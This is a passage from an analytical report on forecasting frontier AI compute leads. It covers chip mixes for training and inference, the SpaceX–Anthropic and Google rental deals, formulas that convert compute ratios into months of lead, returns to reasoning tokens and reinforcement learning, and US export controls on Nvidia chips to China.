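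The waiting also depends partly on how old a rollout the trainer will accept. When the limit rose from 16 model versions to 32, the average step time fell from 75 to 45 seconds, and the model learned about as much per step. In another experiment, with a smaller model and only ten training samples, very stale rollouts slowed learning.

### Whether inference work fills the inference-suited chips

The easiest test is to compare the lowest plausible s with the highest plausible g. If s is higher, the mix of chips does not reduce output, and the forecaster needs no further test. OpenAI used about half its compute for serving in 2025, so s was at least about 0.5 before counting rollouts. It would have lost output only if more than half of its fleet had been inference-suited, and it had not yet deployed its own inference chip. For Anthropic, the lower bound on s is only about a third, so the test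 is less conclusive.

Serving chips may also have spare capacity, because operators install enough for peak demand. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replayed 24 hours of real customer requests on eight H800s running a small model. On average, the chips used 18.9% of their computing units and 14.3% of their memory. These figures may not hold for a frontier model, or for a company as short of compute as Anthropic was in 2026.

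Rollouts can use some of this slack because a delay of a few seconds doesn't harm them, but the chips have to go back to serving customers quickly when demand jumps. In another customer trace, requests in one five-minute window peaked at more than four times the window's average, while reloading the serving model took tens of seconds. ROSE keeps both models in memory, which avoids the reload, and gives customers priority. Its training throughput was 1.3 to 3.3 times that of systems with a fixed set of chips, and it still met its targets for customers' response times. Those comparisons used at most 48 training chips and 64 serving chips.

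Keeping a second model in memory leaves less room for customers' KV caches, which is a serious problem when the model is large. *ModelLess* (2026) proposes handing over a whole group of chips instead, so that only one model occupies them at a time and the switch takes seconds. No direct comparison shows which method works better. Both mainly help a developer that has enough chips for serving but too few for rollouts, and neither helps one that is short of chips for training updates.

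### Whether the chips are interchangeable

The largest possible loss in the two-pool model is g(1 − e), which occurs when none of the work is inference. A forecaster can compare this loss with the uncertainty in the estimate of total compute. If half of the fleet is inference-suited and e is 0.8, the loss is at most 10%. Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 extends more than 25% on either side of the median, so a 10% correction would not be worth making. If e is 0.12 instead, the loss could reach 44%, so the forecaster needs to estimate s.

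Moving chips between jobs can be quite routine when the chips are the same. RLAX lets more urgent jobs, such as serving, take chips from training at any moment. A central controller saves its state about once per training step, including the model version and its place in the list of problems. After an interruption, it reloads that state and repeats the work done since the last save. Unfinished rollouts are lost, but Zhou and colleagues saw no effect on learning after the interruptions in their experiments.

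Moving chips in the other direction, from generation to training, is harder because training needs more memory and spreads the model over the chips differently. *TIDE* (2026) gives an example in which eight H200s each hold a full copy of the model for generation, but hold only four copies in training, each spread over two chips. One free chip can't start training by itself, and with some software the update can begin only when enough chips are free to hold the trainer's whole state. After that, others can join one at a time. Forecasters therefore need to know whether a developer has moved chips between jobs in practice and how long that took, which a specification sheet doesn't show.

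### Renting and swapping

A developer that owns the wrong chips can rent them out and use the income to rent better ones. If the rent from one inference-suited chip pays for q general chips, each surplus chip contributes q units of training, so q replaces e in the formula whenever q is larger. At the rental prices used by Yan and colleagues, q for the H20 is about 0.37. With 60% of the fleet inference-suited and 30% of the work inference, renting would raise output from 64% (at e = 0.12) to 77%, which still leaves a loss of 23%.

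The largest example is SpaceX, which acquired Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. In May it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and more than 300 megawatts of capacity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) that the company had planned for tenfold growth in usage in a year, but that usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic raised its customers' usage limits as soon as it announced the deal.

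Colossus 1 seems to have been worth more for inference than for training. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble using it for its own model, Grok. The site had several generations of chips and an ageing network, and its connections to two other sites more than ten miles away were too slow. In the model's terms, SpaceX owned a cluster with a low e and had too little inference work to fill it, while Anthropic had more inference work than its chips could handle.

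Bloomberg attributes the deal to these problems rather than to surplus capacity. But IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* cites a New York Times report that Colossus used less than half of its computing capacity during 2025. Both accounts can be true if the technical problems caused some of the idleness. SpaceX also rented out newer chips. Within two weeks, Anthropic had expanded the deal to include GB200s in Colossus 2, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*.

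Anthropic's expanded contract covers about 325,000 chips for $1.25 billion per month, and a similar contract gives Google about 110,000 chips for $920 million per month, according to *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic therefore pays about $5.30 per chip per hour, and Google pays about $11.50. Either the chips or the terms must differ considerably, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that a chip in one contract provides as much compute as a chip in the other.

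If each of Anthropic's rented chips counts as at least one H100, the contract added more than a quarter to the 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025. A forecaster who tallied chips by owner would have counted that capacity as SpaceX's. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI own very little of the hardware they use, so a count of owned chips would be nearly useless for both companies.

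Rented capacity can also disappear. The original contracts let either side leave with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could take back its chips if Grok needed them. SpaceX acknowledges in its prospectus that it has to balance Anthropic's needs against the training of Grok-5 in Colossus 2, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*. Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* reports that Anthropic has since committed to much more, with payments that could reach about $3.1 billion per month from December 2026, and that it can leave with 90 days' notice after set dates in early 2027.

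A forecaster can test this condition by checking whether suitable capacity is for rent, how soon it would arrive, and how long the tenant can keep it. Anthropic expected the Colossus 1 chips within a month, but Google's wait was longer. Its payments run from October 2026, four months after the contract became public, and it could cancel if SpaceX failed to deliver the chips by the end of September, after a month's grace, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026). Delays of this length matter for a forecast of who leads next spring but hardly matter for one several years ahead.

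### Whether the mix cancels out

Even a large loss has no effect on a compute lead if both sides suffer it equally. The adjusted lead is

lead in useful output = lead in total compute × (leader's X / rival's X)

Suppose the leader has five times the rival's compute, and each side has the mix of chips and work from the first example. Both produce 68% of what general chips would, so the lead is still fivefold. The forecaster doesn't need to know e, because any error in it affects both sides equally.

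The leader and the rival have to match in their mix of work as well as their mix of chips. If inference is 60% of the rival's work but only 30% of the leader's, the rival loses nothing and the lead falls to 3.4. Small differences in the chips matter less. If 50% of the rival's fleet is suited to inference, compared with 60% of the leader's, and s is 0.3 for both, the lead is 4.3.

The test is to calculate X for both sides with the same assumptions and then vary those assumptions. If the ratio of the two X values stays near 1 throughout, a plain count of H100-equivalents is enough. The ratio is likely to be closer to 1 for two American developers that buy from the same suppliers than for an American and a Chinese developer.

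### Whether a shared input is the real limit

Training-suited and inference-suited chips depend on some of the same scarce inputs, including HBM, the packaging that joins it to the processor, and electricity to run the finished chips. If one of these inputs limits the total number of chips, a developer may be able to change its mix with its next order. The forecaster should then compare how much of that input each side can get.

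A chip suited to inference does not necessarily use less of the scarce input. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and an H20 has 96, so 9,600 gigabytes would be enough for 120 H100s or 100 H20s. Both groups would have about 400 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, but the H100s would have eight times the arithmetic throughput. Where HBM is the only limit, a buyer free to choose either chip would gain no bandwidth for decoding by taking H20s and would lose most of its capacity for training. Gigabytes are a rough measure of HBM supply, because newer stacks are faster and harder to make.

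Electricity works differently, because it limits how many chips can run. A developer with more chips than it can power can run the mix that suits its work and leave the rest switched off. Surplus inference-suited chips then waste money, but they don't reduce output as long as the developer has enough training-suited chips. Signs of a power shortage include chips stored until a data centre is ready for them and high prices for sites that are ready to use. Sean Cray, an analyst at the credit rating agency Moody's, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that SpaceX could charge a premium because its customers needed computing power immediately, while a large data centre can take years to build.

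A forecaster can divide each of a chip's specifications by the amount of the suspected input it uses, as in the HBM example, to see whether changing the mix of chips would help. This test applies to future purchases and is of little use for the next year or two, when most of the chips in use will be ones the developer has already installed.

### Large runs, experiments and changes of method

The mix of chips can limit a developer in some months even when the average share of inference suggests no limit. Suppose 60% of a fleet is inference-suited and e is 0.2. If inference also averages 60% of the work over a year, the simple test finds no loss. But if a large pre-training run cuts inference to 20% of the work for four months, and inference makes up 80% in the other eight, output during the run is 62% of what it would be without a mismatch. The loss over the whole year is 13%. A developer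 can avoid some of this loss by postponing other training work, but a delay to the main run may decide who releases a better model first.

A pre-training run also needs many well-connected chips at the same time. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RLBoost*, contrast this with rollouts, which can run on separate groups of chips that never communicate. Spare capacity in a data centre is often scattered over many machines and racks, so it can be good for generating rollouts but nearly useless for training. The two-pool model doesn't capture this, because it adds up the training output of any number of chips regardless of how they are connected.

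For a single large run, the general chips may be all that count. If 60% of a fleet is inference-suited with e at 0.12, those chips could in theory speed up a run on the remaining 40% by 18%. In practice they might slow it down, since the faster chips would have to wait for them at every step. SpaceX's reported difficulties with several generations of Nvidia chips in one cluster suggest that mixing chips can be a problem even when they all come from one maker.

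Flexible chips also suit experiments because nobody knows in advance what the experiments will need. Demand can vary a great deal even within one reinforcement learning run. In a run that Gao and colleagues examined, some steps required up to 5.7 times as many rollouts as the researchers had specified, because the system kept generating them until it had enough problems with useful differences in score. A developer with general chips can move some of them from updates to rollouts during such steps.

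RLBoost does something similar on purpose. At the start of each step, its training chips generate some of the rollouts while the rented chips load the new parameters. The training chips then switch to training, and the rented chips finish the remaining rollouts. RLBoost adjusts how long the training chips generate rollouts to the number of rented chips available. It also limits how many chips it rents, because beyond a certain number the update determines how long the step takes. Inference-only chips could replace the rented chips but not the training chips, which have to do both jobs.

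Software can get more flexibility from chips a developer already has. *HetRL* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, spreads reinforcement learning over mid-range and older GPUs to relieve a shortage of uniform high-end ones. This kind of software raises e, so flexible chips may become less valuable as it improves.

Finally, the work a specialised chip is used for can change within its lifetime. Rollouts for single-answer mathematics problems are mostly decode, but in the two agent tasks that Gao and colleagues measured, 77% and 86% of all tokens were input. Even with caching, processing that input takes arithmetic, and a chip like the H20 has little arithmetic capacity. A chip bought to generate long mathematical proofs may therefore be less suited to running agents, although both jobs count as inference.

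A developer can estimate how confident it must be that most of its work will be inference before it specialises. Suppose that for the same money, inference-suited chips do 30% more inference than general ones and 80% less training, and that the developer spends 60% of its budget on them. The fleet then produces 18% more than a fully general one if inference turns out to be 70% of the work, and 30% less if inference turns out to be 30%. The developer comes out ahead on average only if it thinks the 70% outcome is more than about 63% likely. In 2022, when pre-training dominated and reasoning models did not exist, few developers would have had good grounds for that much confidence.

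## Converting extra capacity into a capability lead

The simplest way to turn a compute ratio into months is to ask how long the follower will take to grow as large as the leader is today. If the follower's compute multiplies by G every year, it has grown by a factor of Gᵗ after t years. It reaches the leader's present level when Gᵗ equals the compute ratio, R. Solving for t and converting years into months gives

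lead in months = 12 × ln(R) / ln(G)

With a fivefold ratio and fivefold yearly growth, the lead is 12 months.

Compute alone understates the follower's growth, because better methods let a developer reach the same capability with fewer chips. Forecasters therefore often use effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If the follower's compute grows fivefold and its methods become three times as efficient each year, its effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The fivefold ratio then corresponds to a lead of 7.1 months.

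| Follower's yearly growth | Lead at a twofold ratio, months | Fivefold ratio | Tenfold ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4-fold | 6.8 | 15.8 | 22.6 |
| 5-fold | 5.2 | 12.0 | 17.2 |
| 15-fold | 3.1 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| 100-fold | 1.8 | 4.2 | 6.0 |

The 3.4 is Dean's projection for the yearly growth of the leading developer's compute, excluding gains from better methods. The bottom row combines fivefold yearly growth in compute with a 20-fold yearly gain in efficiency. That efficiency gain is very fast, but some evidence supports it for developers behind the leader.

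The AI Futures Project gets its lead of three to six months partly by using a smaller ratio. It expects the leading American project to have 15% to 20% of the world's compute and a unified Chinese project to have 10%, so R is between 1.5 and 2. The formula then gives a lead of 1.8 to 3.1 months if growth (G) is 15-fold, or 4.0 to 6.8 months if it is 3.4-fold. The published range is plausible, but it depends as much on G as on the number of chips.

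The formula assumes steady growth. If the follower's compute growth slows from fivefold to twofold a year, while methods still improve threefold a year, the same fivefold compute ratio gives a lead of 10.8 months instead of 7.1. If the leader's compute keeps growing faster than the follower's, the ratio increases.

The formula also assumes that both sides have equally good methods, so the 7.1 months applies only if the follower gets every improvement as soon as the leader does. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* helps with the opposite case. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a standard economic equation for how a developer improves its own methods:

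dM/dt ∝ M^(1−β) × E^λ

M is the efficiency of the methods, E is the compute spent on experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. More experiments speed up progress, but each further percentage gain in efficiency is harder than the last. If the follower copies nothing and always has the compute that the leader had a year earlier, for both experiments and training, it makes the same discoveries a year later, and the lead is 12 months however fast methods improve.

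Most cases lie between these two. If each of the leader's methods reaches the follower after six months, the leader's methods are always about 1.7 times as efficient as the follower's. The effective ratio is then 8.7, and the lead is 9.6 months.

### Separate ratios for separate kinds of work

A single ratio also assumes a single kind of compute. Suppose most of the leader's extra chips are suited to inference. It might have 1.5 times the follower's capacity for pre-training, 5 times for reinforcement learning, 4 times for experiments and 10 times for running finished models. To combine these ratios, a forecaster gives each kind of work a weight, which is its share of the improvement when all four grow by the same factor. The combined ratio is

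R = R₁^w₁ × R₂^w₂ × R₃^w₃ × R₄^w₄

where the weights add up to one. The next table applies three sets of invented weights to the same leader and follower, and assumes that the follower's effective compute grows 15-fold a year for every kind of work.

| Pre-training | Reinforcement learning | Experiments | Use | Combined ratio | Lead, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 2.7 | 4.5 |
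| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 10% | 20% | 20% | 50% | 6.0 | 7.9 |

How much weight a forecaster should give to each use of extra capacity depends on what is being predicted. Extra capacity for running models should get almost no weight for a test that allows only one short answer, but it may deserve the most weight for a month-long software project.

The combined ratio also allows more of one kind of compute to offset any shortage of another, which is reasonable only for modest differences. Reinforcement learning, for example, needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) therefore predicts a model's performance after reinforcement learning from the combination of its size, pre-training data and reinforcement learning compute.

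### Returns to longer reasoning

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured how using more tokens on a task affects a model's performance. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three successive releases each from Anthropic's Claude Opus line and OpenAI's GPT-5 line on five benchmarks. Each model had five tries at each task under each of two conditions, and could submit answers repeatedly during a try. The software reported whether each answer was right in one condition, and only confirmed that it had saved the answer in the other. When a try became very long, the model summarised its earlier work and continued from the summary.

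Each attempt had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, counting both input and output. The table compares results at these budgets with results at the largest budget evaluators normally allow.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Tested budget, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
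| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

If each doubling of tokens adds the same number of points, a developer that can use five times as many tokens per task gains about 8 points on FrontierMath, 4 on Humanity's Last Exam and practically none on HealthBench. The FrontierMath figure is rough, because the test used only 12 problems and the gains differed widely between models. The scoring is also generous, because a task counted as solved if any submission was right, even when the model had no way to identify the right one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models received feedback on whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they did not.

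McFadyen and colleagues treated a model's score as having levelled off if a further tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one point. All six models had levelled off on HealthBench within the usual token budget, but none had on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. In a separate set of hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the newer ones kept improving. Extra inference capacity is therefore more useful to a developer that also has the better model.

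Extra capacity also helps less if a developer can only spread it across many short attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that had the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any of them worked. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. Newer models gained less from splitting, and a few did worse. For hard problems, a developer therefore needs chips that can sustain long attempts with large caches, as well as a high total output.

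Epoch AI reports that scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. At that rate, a developer with five times as many tokens could reach the score six months earlier. But each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the cost of reaching the score fell only about threefold, and a budget five times as large was worth nearly 12 months. Epoch AI estimates more broadly that the cost of a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, which makes a fivefold budget worth 8 to 12 months. These figures apply only to tasks that a model can solve given enough tokens.

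### Returns to reinforcement learning

Extra inference capacity can also produce more rollouts, but their value depends on how far training has already gone. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted results from more than 400,000 chip-hours of training to an S-shaped curve:

score = S₀ + (A − S₀) / (1 + (H/C)ᴮ)

S₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling the score approaches, and C is the compute used so far. H is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

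In one set of tests, B was about 2 for ScaleRL, the method that Khatri and colleagues recommend. At that value, increasing compute fivefold from H/5 to H raises the share of the possible gain achieved from 4% to 50%. The next fivefold increase raises it to 96%, and the one after that adds less than four percentage points. A fivefold lead in reinforcement learning compute can therefore be worth nearly half of the possible gain or almost nothing, depending on how much compute the trailing developer uses.

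In the largest test, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics for 100,000 chip-hours. They fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and it closely predicted the second half. The fitted ceiling for ScaleRL was 0.61, meaning that the model would solve 61% of new problems of the same kind with unlimited training. This ceiling varied by about 0.02 between repeated runs.

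Larger models, longer rollouts and larger batches raised the performance ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer also raised it, from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the method, by reducing the mismatch between generator and trainer. Asynchronous training, which keeps generators busy, mainly let the model approach the ceiling with less compute. Longer rollouts slowed progress at first and improved results only later, so they favour a developer with plenty of memory and bandwidth.

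The conversion formula fails when the leader and the follower have different ceilings. A follower whose ceiling is 0.52 cannot reach 0.55 by adding compute unless it also changes its method or its model. A leader close to its own ceiling gains little from extra compute while the follower catches up. Khatri and colleagues also trained a much larger mixture-of-experts model, which overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A lead in pre-training can thus replace a large amount of reinforcement learning.

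The ceiling for frontier models is less clear. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* reports that its runs were too short to locate one reliably. A ceiling measured on one set of problems is also a poor guide to other subjects. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Curves fitted early in training predicted later scores well for some subjects and badly for others.

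Their results also show that reinforcement learning and repeated attempts can partly replace each other. On most of the mathematics tests, the trained model was more likely to succeed in one attempt, but the original model solved more problems when both had 1,024 attempts. The exception was a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved. Training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

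Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argues that reinforcement learning gives poor returns compared with longer reasoning. He compares two charts of mathematics competition scores that OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in inference tokens raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Because the second slope is half as steep, matching the gain from more tokens would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. The training curve of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, fits this pattern: its score rose from 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute increased 10,000-fold.

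He then compares both with pre-training. Earlier studies suggest that 1,000 times the inference compute has about the same effect as 100 times the training compute, so he estimates that getting this effect from reinforcement learning would take a million times the compute. If compute for experiments is left out, these equivalences imply weights in the combined ratio of one-half for pre-training, one-third for inference and one-sixth for reinforcement learning. With these weights, the inference-heavy leader described above would have a combined ratio of about 3.5 and a lead of 5.5 months.

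Ord attributes the large early gains to how little compute reinforcement learning needed at first. Increasing it tenfold, from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute, raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord expected room for one more tenfold increase that would add little to the total in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the original version of the argument from October 2025. The later version allows for a factor of 10 or 100.

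Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin. The figure comes from a few points on charts whose compute axis had no numbers, although Ord's later version reproduces a chart with numbers. Epoch AI's stronger objection is that better algorithms can change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, the usual open method. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement learning compute efficiently while that compute was a small part of the total.

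Longer rollouts may explain part of the poor slope. If average rollout length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times the compute allows only about 10 times as many steps. A developer could limit that growth, so the slope Ord measured need not be permanent. His weights are a reasonable starting point for models like o1 and o3, but a forecaster should also try a weight for reinforcement learning at least twice as large.

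### Automated research

The largest claims for inference capacity concern AI agents that do research. In an April 2025 forecast, Dean gives the following best guess of how a leading developer will divide its compute.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
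| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |

In the forecast's summary, the developer runs about a million copies of a superhuman AI at the end of 2027, each producing 500 words per second, or 50 times the speed of human thought. This takes 6% of the developer's compute, mostly on specialised inference chips. The forecast's detailed table gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second, which is about half the total output. Anyone using the million-copy figure should therefore allow for an uncertainty of at least a factor of two.

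The specialised chip is hypothetical. Dean gives it the arithmetic throughput of 100 H100s, but the memory bandwidth and roughly the memory capacity of 200. With H100s of the same total arithmetic throughput, the developer could run roughly half as many copies at the same speed. Most of the million copies therefore come from the projected fleet of 15 million H100-equivalents and the projected shrinking of the best model from 10 trillion to 2 trillion parameters during 2027.

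Later estimates have replaced several of Dean's inputs. He assumed that serving customers took 30% of the leading developer's compute in 2025, but the reported share for OpenAI was about half. He put training runs at 40% and experiments at 4% in 2024, but Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute that year, which suggests that much of the 40% was exploratory work. Li estimates that the world's total arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.25-fold in Dean's forecast. Dean's average of a million H100-equivalents for the leading developer in 2025 is consistent with Epoch AI's later estimates for OpenAI at the start and end of that year.

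A common objection is that experiments, rather than researchers, limit the speed of research. An agent can propose a new training method in minutes, but testing it may take thousands of chips for a week. For 2024, Dean assumes 10,000 H100s for experiments and about 1,000 employees, or 10 chips per employee. At the end of 2027, there would be about nine H100-equivalents per AI copy. But a copy thinks about 40 times as fast as a person, so for the same amount of thinking it would have about a fiftieth of the compute that a 2024 employee had to test ideas. For this reason, Dean keeps the share of compute for running AI researchers at 6%.

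The AI Futures Project replies that its forecast already includes the bottleneck. In its model, a thousandfold increase in researchers, each as good as the best human, speeds up progress only 25-fold. If the relationship is a simple power law, five times as many agents would make research about 2.1 times as fast.

The 25-fold figure may still be too high. The AI Futures Project notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour, and cites this as evidence that compute matters more than talent. Economists often assume that an input's share of spending reflects its contribution to output. On that assumption, labour's exponent would be one-seventh, and a thousandfold increase in labour would speed up research only 2.7 times. That estimate is probably too low, because much of the compute serves customers, but it shows how much the result depends on the exponent. *Forecasting AI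 Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses an equation whose only input is experiment compute, so extra researchers add nothing.

Good agents could also ease the bottleneck by choosing better experiments, catching mistakes before a run starts and learning more from small models. Chips suited to inference could do much of the work in reinforcement learning experiments. Nobody has measured how much either would help at a frontier developer.

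Faster research would make a lead grow over time. Suppose agents do nearly all the research on both sides, the follower's methods improve threefold a year, and the leader works 2.1 times as fast. After a year, the leader's methods are about 3.4 times as efficient as the follower's, which adds 5.4 months to the lead at 15-fold growth. This is close to an upper limit, because it assumes the leader has enough compute for experiments and that none of its discoveries reach the follower.

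### What shrinks a lead

Leading developers' discoveries reach their followers. The AI Futures Project says they spread through published papers, conversations with a rival's model, theft and the hiring of a rival's researchers, and considers this spread the main reason why the large developers are within about a year of one another. A developer can slow the spread with stricter security, though this also hinders its own research somewhat.

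Some methods are less useful to a follower because they need a lot of compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tested improvements to language models at several small scales. Those it classes as independent of compute had the same effect as up to 3.5 times more training compute. Those that depend on compute made the smallest models worse and matched the baseline only as the models grew. The experiments did not reach the scale at which these methods should help, so their benefit to a leader is inferred from the trend. If the trend continues, a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute could gain less from these methods even with access to all the published research.

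Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, lets a follower skip part of the search for good reasoning. The stronger model generates worked solutions, and the follower's model learns to imitate them. Epoch AI believes that training on a rival's outputs narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold. If distillation reduces the ratio in the formula from 10 to 2.5, the lead at 15-fold growth falls from 10.2 months to 4.1.

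A distilled model can be weaker than its scores suggest. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do unusually well on benchmarks. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on 40,000 mathematics solutions from a larger Qwen model. The Gemma model got worse at every kind of non-mathematical task tested. The Qwen model also got worse at many, but it improved on some tests of knowledge and planning, probably because its teacher came from the same family. A rival would copy solutions in many subjects, which should reduce the damage. But it can't copy a model that the leader hasn't released, so any time the leader keeps its best model private adds directly to its lead.

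One measure, how fast followers catch up, covers all these routes. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines estimates of training compute with scores on a general index of model performance to calculate how quickly the compute needed for each level of performance fell after the first model reached it. The median rate is 16-fold a year and a weighted average is 60-fold. The author expects about 20-fold for the following year.

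In a LessWrong comment on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader objected that the result depends heavily on a few models. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 used a lot of compute for their performance, so later models could easily match them with less. The reader expected the method to give rates similar to those in earlier studies if these models were excluded. The objection matters for forecasts because a follower catches up faster when the leader has used compute inefficiently.

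Within MIRI's range, the choice of catch-up rate makes little difference. If the follower's compute grows fivefold a year, a fivefold compute advantage amounts to a lead of 4.4 months when catch-up progress is 16-fold a year and 3.4 months when it is 60-fold. These rates already include distillation and published methods, so subtracting more for them would count them twice.

### What a benchmark gap misses

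Benchmarks measure how well a model does a task, but a lead in inference capacity mainly affects how many tasks a developer can do and how quickly. Suppose two developers have equally good models, but one can run 600,000 copies and the other 120,000. The benchmark gap is zero months, but the first developer can do five times as much work. RAND observed that limits on compute affect a single training run less than everything else a country does with AI, and the same applies to companies.

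The conversion formula can express this difference in months if G is the yearly growth in the number of copies the follower can run at a given capability level. If the cost of that capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year and the follower doubles its inference spending, G is between 10 and 20. The follower then needs six to eight months to run as many copies as the leader does today, even though their models have the same score.

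The speed of a leader's model copies is harder to match than their number. In Dean's example, 1,000 of his hypothetical inference chips run a model with 10 trillion parameters. They can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. The second setting makes each copy 30 times as fast but cuts total output by a factor of about 15. A leader with spare capacity can accept that loss for its most urgent work, such as a long proof in which every step depends on the previous one. A follower can do the same only by giving up a larger share of its other work.

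Comparing models at equal token budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend, is the usual way to make benchmarks fair. It is right for finding out which model is better, but it hides this advantage. A developer with five times the capacity may be able to use 10 million tokens on a problem where its rival can use only 2 million. To compare what the two can achieve in practice, a forecaster needs each model's score at the token budget its developer can supply, and the number of problems each model can work on at once.

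## The United States and China as a worked case

When forecasters convert a compute lead into months, they most often compare the United States and China. American export rules have affected both the number and kinds of AI chips China has, so the method has to start with those rules.

### How the rules treated each kind of chip

The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, measures chips by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on, so an H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) requires a licence to export chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China, and sets lower limits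 for chips with high performance for their area.

Nvidia designed a chip to fit each version of the rules. The 2022 limits combined arithmetic speed with the speed of the links between chips, so Nvidia made the H800, an H100 with slower links. The 2023 rule also covered the H800, so Nvidia cut arithmetic speed instead and made the H20. The H20 has more memory and more memory bandwidth than the H100 because neither rule limited them. China lost access to the chips best suited to training but could still buy one that was good at decode.

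| Chip | 16-bit TFLOP/s | TPP | Memory, gigabytes | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,370 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 12,000 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,800 | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 180 | 8.0 |

According to a filing by Nvidia (2025), the US government told the company on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to export the H20, or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said the chips might end up in a supercomputer, which is a concern about large clusters rather than inference specifically. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the quarter to 27 April, and a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and supply orders that no longer had enough buyers.

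By late July the government had signalled that it might allow sales again as part of a trade truce with China, Fortune (2025) reported. But sales did not recover, and totalled only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, according to Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

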